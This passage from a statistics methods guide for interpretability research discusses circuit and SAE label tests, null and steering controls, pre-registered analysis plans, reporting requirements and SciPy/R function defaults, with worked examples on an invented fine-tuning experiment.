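Two circuits that programmers had built into small transformers passed all three tests. Researchers had discovered the other four circuits in trained models. Of these, the circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and the one for completing code documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for indirect object identification and for comparing years, both in GPT-2 small, failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect object identification circuit and 50% from the year-comparison circuit with little effect on how well they matched the model.

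All four circuits still did far better than chance in a more lenient test. The two GPT-2 circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the other two did better than random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing random connections outside that circuit.

In the strict tests, a circuit passes when the result is not significant. A small data set therefore makes passing easier, and so does the Bonferroni correction, because it makes unnecessary connections harder to detect. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real departures. With a test in the style of TOST (two one-sided tests), a small sample would not make passing easier.

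### What a passed null control doesn't guarantee

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a common rule for labeling SAE features. The rule assigns a token to a feature as its concept if the token follows the feature's strongest activations more than four times as often as it occurs overall. The study trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The rule rejected all 16 nulls tested, including random directions and scrambled features.

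The study then took the 150 features with the strongest association in each SAE and removed each from the residual stream, on text not used for training or labelling. It counted a label as supported if the model's predictions of the concept worsened significantly more than its other predictions. Of the 405 features it could evaluate, 45% passed. Only 0.5% of matched control features passed, so multiple testing explains very little of the 45%. But the ablation did not support more than half of the labels, even though the labelling rule had rejected every null hypothesis.

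The ablation may have missed some real effects. In Pythia-160M, it detected 90% of the directions constructed to affect a particular token and supported 40% of the labels. In Pythia-410M, the constructed directions often had the wrong effect, so they couldn't be used to measure the test's sensitivity. Activating features where they were normally inactive supported 65% of the labels. 30% of the labels had no support from either intervention.

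### Choosing a better null

A network with random weights is often too easy to beat. Training changes almost everything about a network, so a better score than a random one doesn't support any particular mechanism. Random weights are also useless for many behavioural experiments, because a network that produces gibberish has no refusals to remove. And failing to beat a random network doesn't mean that the trained one lacks the information, which may already be present in the embeddings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore lists several alternatives. They answer different questions:

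| Null | What a better score suggests |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Training contributes something |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | The layers add something to the embeddings |
| Shuffled labels | The activations contain information about the labels |
| Randomly rotated activations | The result depends on particular axes, such as neurons |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Later training contributes something |

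Reruns of the same recipe are another baseline when the claim is about the effect of training data.

For steering, the usual null is a random direction of equal length, which tests whether the effect depends on the direction or only on the size of the change to the activations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen against three features at once and found meaningless placeholder codes in 7 of 72 answers. With 50 random directions that distorted the activations by about the same amount, the codes appeared in 6 of 2,400 answers. But the random directions also reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary to 65% of normal, so a researcher who compared feature steering only with the unsteered model would have blamed the features for damage that almost any large change causes.

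A random direction may also be too weak a control because it doesn't correspond to anything the model represents. As a harder control, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose five other sets of three features that were active in ordinary answers, and matched the size of the push. None of the 360 resulting answers contained the codes, though many were damaged in other ways.

A researcher who ablates a direction φ should compare it with control directions that carry about as much of the activation as φ does. Matching the norms of the vectors isn't enough, because ablation removes the activation's entire component along a direction, regardless of the length of the vector that defines it. In a space with 2,000 dimensions, a random direction contains on average 1/2,000 of the activation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing.

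## How should the test be chosen and the result reported?

The right test depends on the claim, the unit of analysis, the scale and the planned comparisons. A researcher who settles these after seeing her results can choose whichever combination gives the answer she hoped for, so she should make the five decisions below, in order, before training any models.

### Five decisions before training

1. State the claim in one sentence, including what it generalises to. "Fine-tuning checkpoint A on the target data gives a higher mean projection than the control data" is a claim about training runs, not about one model.
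2. Name the unit of analysis and the estimand. For that claim, they are the run and the difference between two population means. If she will train only one model and wants to know which data will probably give the higher projection, the estimand is the probability of superiority.
3. Decide whether the data are paired. Caldwell (2025), in *An Introduction to t_TOST*, analyses a classic data set on ten patients who each took two sleeping drugs. Treating the results as two separate groups gives p = 0.08, while comparing each patient's two results gives p = 0.003. The paired analysis is the right one because the same patients took both drugs.
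4. Fix the scale, the equivalence margin and the primary contrast. In the invented experiment, these could be the raw projection, δ = 0.5 and the interaction. The number of runs follows from these choices.
5. Choose the test. Welch's test suits a difference in means, and its standard error also works for TOST and for the interaction contrast. For paired data, she can run a one-sample t-test on the differences. For superiority, she can use the Mann-Whitney test, or the permutation version of Brunner-Munzel if the spreads may differ. The bootstrap is for quantities without a standard error formula.

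### What each method can deliver

The table shows what to expect from two groups of equal size. Entries marked C come from calculation, S from simulation and J from judgement. Unless an entry gives another number, it applies to the largest group size in its row, or to 50 runs in the last row. Effects and margins are in standard deviations (SD) and assume 80% power, normal data and equal spreads. The TOST margins also assume that the two true means are equal.

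| Runs per cell | Effect Welch's test detects | Exact Mann-Whitney test | Coverage of a 95% percentile bootstrap interval | Smallest margin for TOST | Reasonable use (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 3.1 SD (C) | Never significant (C) | 67% with two runs (C) | 3.0 SD (C), but power predictions are unreliable (S) | Describe the runs and train more |
| 4–5 | 2.0 SD (C, S) | With four runs, significant only if the groups separate completely (C) | 88% (C) | 2.1 SD (C) | Welch's test for very large effects |
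| 6–10 | 1.3 SD (C) | With six runs, significant if at most 5 of the 36 pairs go the other way (C) | 92% (C) | 1.4 SD (C) | Welch's test for large effects, TOST for wide margins |
| 11–20 | 0.9 SD (C) | As powerful as Welch's test on normal data, and more powerful with long tails (S) | 94% (C) | 0.9 SD (C) | Either test, depending on the estimand |
| Above 20 | 0.6 SD (C) | Unequal spreads still cause false positives (C, S) | Almost 95% (C), but lower with skewed data (S) | 0.6 SD (C) | Bootstrap for composite scores as well |

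With six runs per cell, Welch's test needs a difference of about 1.8 SD, and TOST needs a margin of about the same size. The difference at A (2.7 SD) is well above that, but the margin of 0.5 at B (1.9 SD) is only just above it. An interaction contrast needs effects and margins up to 1.4 times as large.

### When the tests disagree

Suppose the target projections at A had been 1.4, 1.4, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1. Welch's test would give p = 0.04, and the Mann-Whitney test would give about 0.2. A plot would show that four seeds responded strongly and two didn't respond at all, which explains the difference. The two weak runs lose most of their comparisons with the control runs, and this has a large effect on the Mann-Whitney test because it counts pairs. Welch's test also uses how far the other four runs are above the controls.

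The gap between 1.4 and 2.9 makes normality doubtful, and an exact permutation test on the means gives p = 0.054. If she had planned to use Welch's test, she can report a significant difference in means, but she should call the evidence weak. She shouldn't claim that target runs usually have higher projections. The data may raise the projection with some seeds and not others, and she would need new runs to test that.

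Suppose one of the original target runs had a projection of 9.1 instead of 3.1. The difference in means would double to 2.0, but Welch's p-value would rise from 0.004 to 0.14 because most of the variance would come from that one run. The Mann-Whitney p-value would still be 0.0022, because the test uses only ranks and 9.1 would rank highest. She should check the run for faults and exclude it only under a rule she wrote beforehand. If it stays in, she has strong evidence that the two distributions differ but a poor estimate of the difference in means. The evidence that target runs tend to have higher projections is weaker than 0.0022 suggests, because the spreads are so unequal.

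Sometimes both results are correct because they address different questions. In Singh's compression experiment, the ranking of the two methods depended on the calibration sample in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark. But when Singh resampled the five calibration samples and the test items, the ranking by average accuracy reversed in fewer than 5% of resamples for six of the eight combinations. In the three combinations that showed both patterns, a single calibration sample could favour the wrong method, but the average over five was fairly stable.

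### One primary test or several?

If researchers choose a single test in advance, readers know which result would have counted against the claim, and nobody can pick the most favourable p-value afterwards. The argument for running several tests is that six runs are too few to check whether any one test's assumptions hold, and readers should be able to see if a conclusion depends on an assumption such as normality.

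A researcher can run several tests if she plans which one will decide the claim and reports the others whatever they show. She should list the others in the plan too. These additional tests are most informative when they change one assumption and keep the estimand. For a claim about means, a permutation test on the means is therefore a better check than the Mann-Whitney test, which also changes the estimand.

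### A plan fixed in advance

The analysis plan for the compression experiment dates from July, before the first main job ran, and Singh published it with the results in August 2026. It sets a margin of 2 percentage points for TOST and rules out treating a non-significant difference as equivalence. It applies Holm's correction to the planned comparisons of methods within each family of benchmark and model. The two-level bootstrap draws the five calibration seeds with replacement, then draws test items within each selected seed, using the same draws for both methods. This keeps the pairs intact, because both methods received the same calibration text for each seed.

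The plan also required Singh to repeat a failed build with the same seed and text. Singh could exclude an item only if a loading or scoring error affected every method. Any change to the plan required a dated note stating whether Singh had already seen results.

Singh used a counting rule rather than a significance test to judge the main hypothesis, that the calibration sample can matter as much as the choice of method. The hypothesis counted as supported if the ranking of the methods reversed between samples in at least three of the eight combinations, or if, in at least four, one method's accuracy varied across samples by at least the average gap between the methods. The ranking reversed in five combinations, and accuracy varied by at least that much in seven.

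Fixing the rule beforehand kept Singh from adjusting the thresholds afterward, but it doesn't establish the rule's false-positive rate. If two methods were equally good on average and the five differences were independent, all five would have the same sign only 2 × (½)⁵ = 6% of the time. In the other 94% of cases, the ranking would reverse at least once, even if the calibration text changed accuracy only slightly. Reversals therefore show that the difference between the methods is small relative to the noise, which may itself be small.

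A second plan, for an audit of published claims about compressed models, was less precise. It set the same 2-point margin but added "at the claim's own margin when it states one". Singh first found that 1 of 12 claims relied on too small an evaluation. Treating each source's largest reported difference as its margin raised the count to 5, and a ruling on one claim reduced it to 4. Singh reported 4 for ten days, then returned to the 2-point margin because no source had stated its own margin. The final count was 1 of 11. A plan should give the margin as a number and specify exactly when any other margin applies.

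### What a report must contain

- A plot of every run in every cell, not only means with error bars.
- The number of runs per cell and the unit of analysis, with the number of prompts given separately.
- Every failed, repeated or excluded run, with the reason.
- The estimate and its interval in raw units. A standardised effect size can follow if the report says which standard deviation it uses.
- The name of the test, the exact p-value and the degrees of freedom. For the comparison at A, 10 degrees of freedom would reveal Student's test and 5.8 would reveal Welch's.
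- The equivalence margin, the reason for it and when the researcher fixed it.
- The type of bootstrap interval, and whether she resampled runs, items or both.
- The number of layers, directions, outcomes and tests she tried, including those she doesn't show.

Singh presents one comparison both briefly and in full. The brief version gives only the two accuracies, 74.28% and 73.70%. The full version adds the margin, an interval, and the share of problems that only one method got right. That share was 17.66%, with 9.12% solved only by the more accurate method and 8.54% only by the other. The full version also includes the number of problems needed to show equivalence within 2 points, which is 2,730, while the experiment used 1,000.

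That requirement is too low. Singh's formula accounts for the estimate missing the margin on only one side, so 2,730 problems would give 60% power. Reaching the stated 80% takes about 3,780. The full version also omits the equivalence test that Singh recommends, and it shows a 95% interval instead of the 90% interval required for two one-sided tests (TOST).

### A results paragraph for the invented experiment

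Here is how the researcher could report all three claims. Like the data, the steering result and the other details of her plan are invented.

> We fine-tuned 24 models, six for each combination of training data and starting checkpoint, each with its own seed. No run failed and we excluded none. The outcome is each run's mean projection on φ over the same 100 prompts. We chose the layer, prompts and direction before fine-tuning and tested no others. All tests use Welch's method with the run as the unit. Our primary comparison was the interaction between training data and checkpoint. Relative to the control data, the target data raised the projection by 0.90 more at checkpoint A than at B (95% interval 0.32 to 1.48, t = 3.45, 10.6 degrees of freedom, p = 0.006). At A, the target data raised the projection by 1.00 (95% interval 0.47 to 1.53, t = 4.66, 5.8 degrees of freedom, p = 0.004). At B,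 the estimated effect was 0.10, and its 90% interval (−0.18 to 0.38) was within our equivalence margin of ±0.5 (TOST, 6.7 degrees of freedom, p = 0.016). We fixed this margin before fine-tuning because smaller shifts had no noticeable effect on answers when we steered models from B. All three p-values stay below 0.05 after Holm's correction. The figure shows all 24 runs. Target runs varied more than control runs, especially at A. These results concern two data sets and two checkpoints.

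A poor version might read:

> Target data significantly strengthened the concept at checkpoint A (p < 0.001, n = 600) but had no effect at checkpoint B (p > 0.05), showing that the effect depends on the checkpoint. Bootstrap intervals with 10,000 resamples confirmed these results.

| Wording | Fault |
|---|---|
| "strengthened the concept" | She measured a projection on one direction, and doesn't say how she chose it |
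| "p < 0.001, n = 600" | She counts prompts as observations, and gives no estimate, interval or degrees of freedom |
| "had no effect" | A non-significant difference isn't evidence of equivalence, and she sets no margin |
| "showing that the effect depends on the checkpoint" | She compares two significance levels and never tests the interaction |
| "Bootstrap intervals … confirmed" | She doesn't say which type she used or what she resampled, and the same data can't confirm themselves |

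### Functions and their defaults

| Task | SciPy | R |
|---|---|---|
| Welch's test | `ttest_ind(a, b, equal_var=False)` | `t.test(a, b)` |
| Paired t-test | `ttest_rel(a, b)` | `t.test(a, b, paired=TRUE)` |
| Exact Mann-Whitney test | `mannwhitneyu(a, b, method=PermutationMethod())` | `wilcox_test` in the coin package, with `distribution="exact"` |
| Equivalence | `ttest_ind(a, b, equal_var=False).confidence_interval(0.90)` | `t_TOST(x=a, y=b, eqb=0.5)` in the TOSTER package |
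| Bootstrap interval | `bootstrap((a, b), statistic)` | `boot` and `boot.ci` in the boot package |

SciPy's `ttest_ind` runs Student's test by default, not Welch's. In one example from the documentation, a group of 500 observations is compared with a more variable group of 100. Student's test gives p = 0.005, and Welch's gives p = 0.064. The option `nan_policy='omit'` drops missing values, so a failed run can disappear from the analysis without a warning. Setting `trim=0.2` removes a fifth of the values from each end of a group, rounded down, so it does nothing to a group of four or fewer runs.

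SciPy's *mannwhitneyu* automatically uses the normal approximation if both groups have more than eight observations or if there is any tie, and the exact test otherwise. The one tie at A therefore triggers the approximation. The permutation option in the table handles ties, but with eight or more runs per group it gives an exact result only if the user raises the number of relabellings above the default of 9,999.

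By default, SciPy's `bootstrap` calculates a BCa interval from 9,999 resamples and treats the groups as unpaired. The documentation describes its two-sample example as a percentile interval, but its code computes a "basic" interval, so anyone who copies the code and the description will report the wrong method. In R, `boot` resamples all the data together unless the user passes the group labels as `strata`.

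Caldwell's `t_TOST` uses Welch's test for independent groups. It prints a 90% interval next to the ordinary difference test, and the two are easy to misread together. For example, when the sleep data are treated as separate groups, the interval runs from −3.05 to −0.11 hours and excludes zero, but the difference test isn't significant at 0.05. The function prints a warning about bias if the user sets the margin in standard deviations. A companion function, `tsum_TOST`, takes only means, standard deviations and group sizes, so readers can test equivalence themselves when a paper reports those.

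R's `lm` and `aov` pool the variances of all four cells when they test the interaction, so the researcher has to code the Welch version herself, which takes only a few lines.
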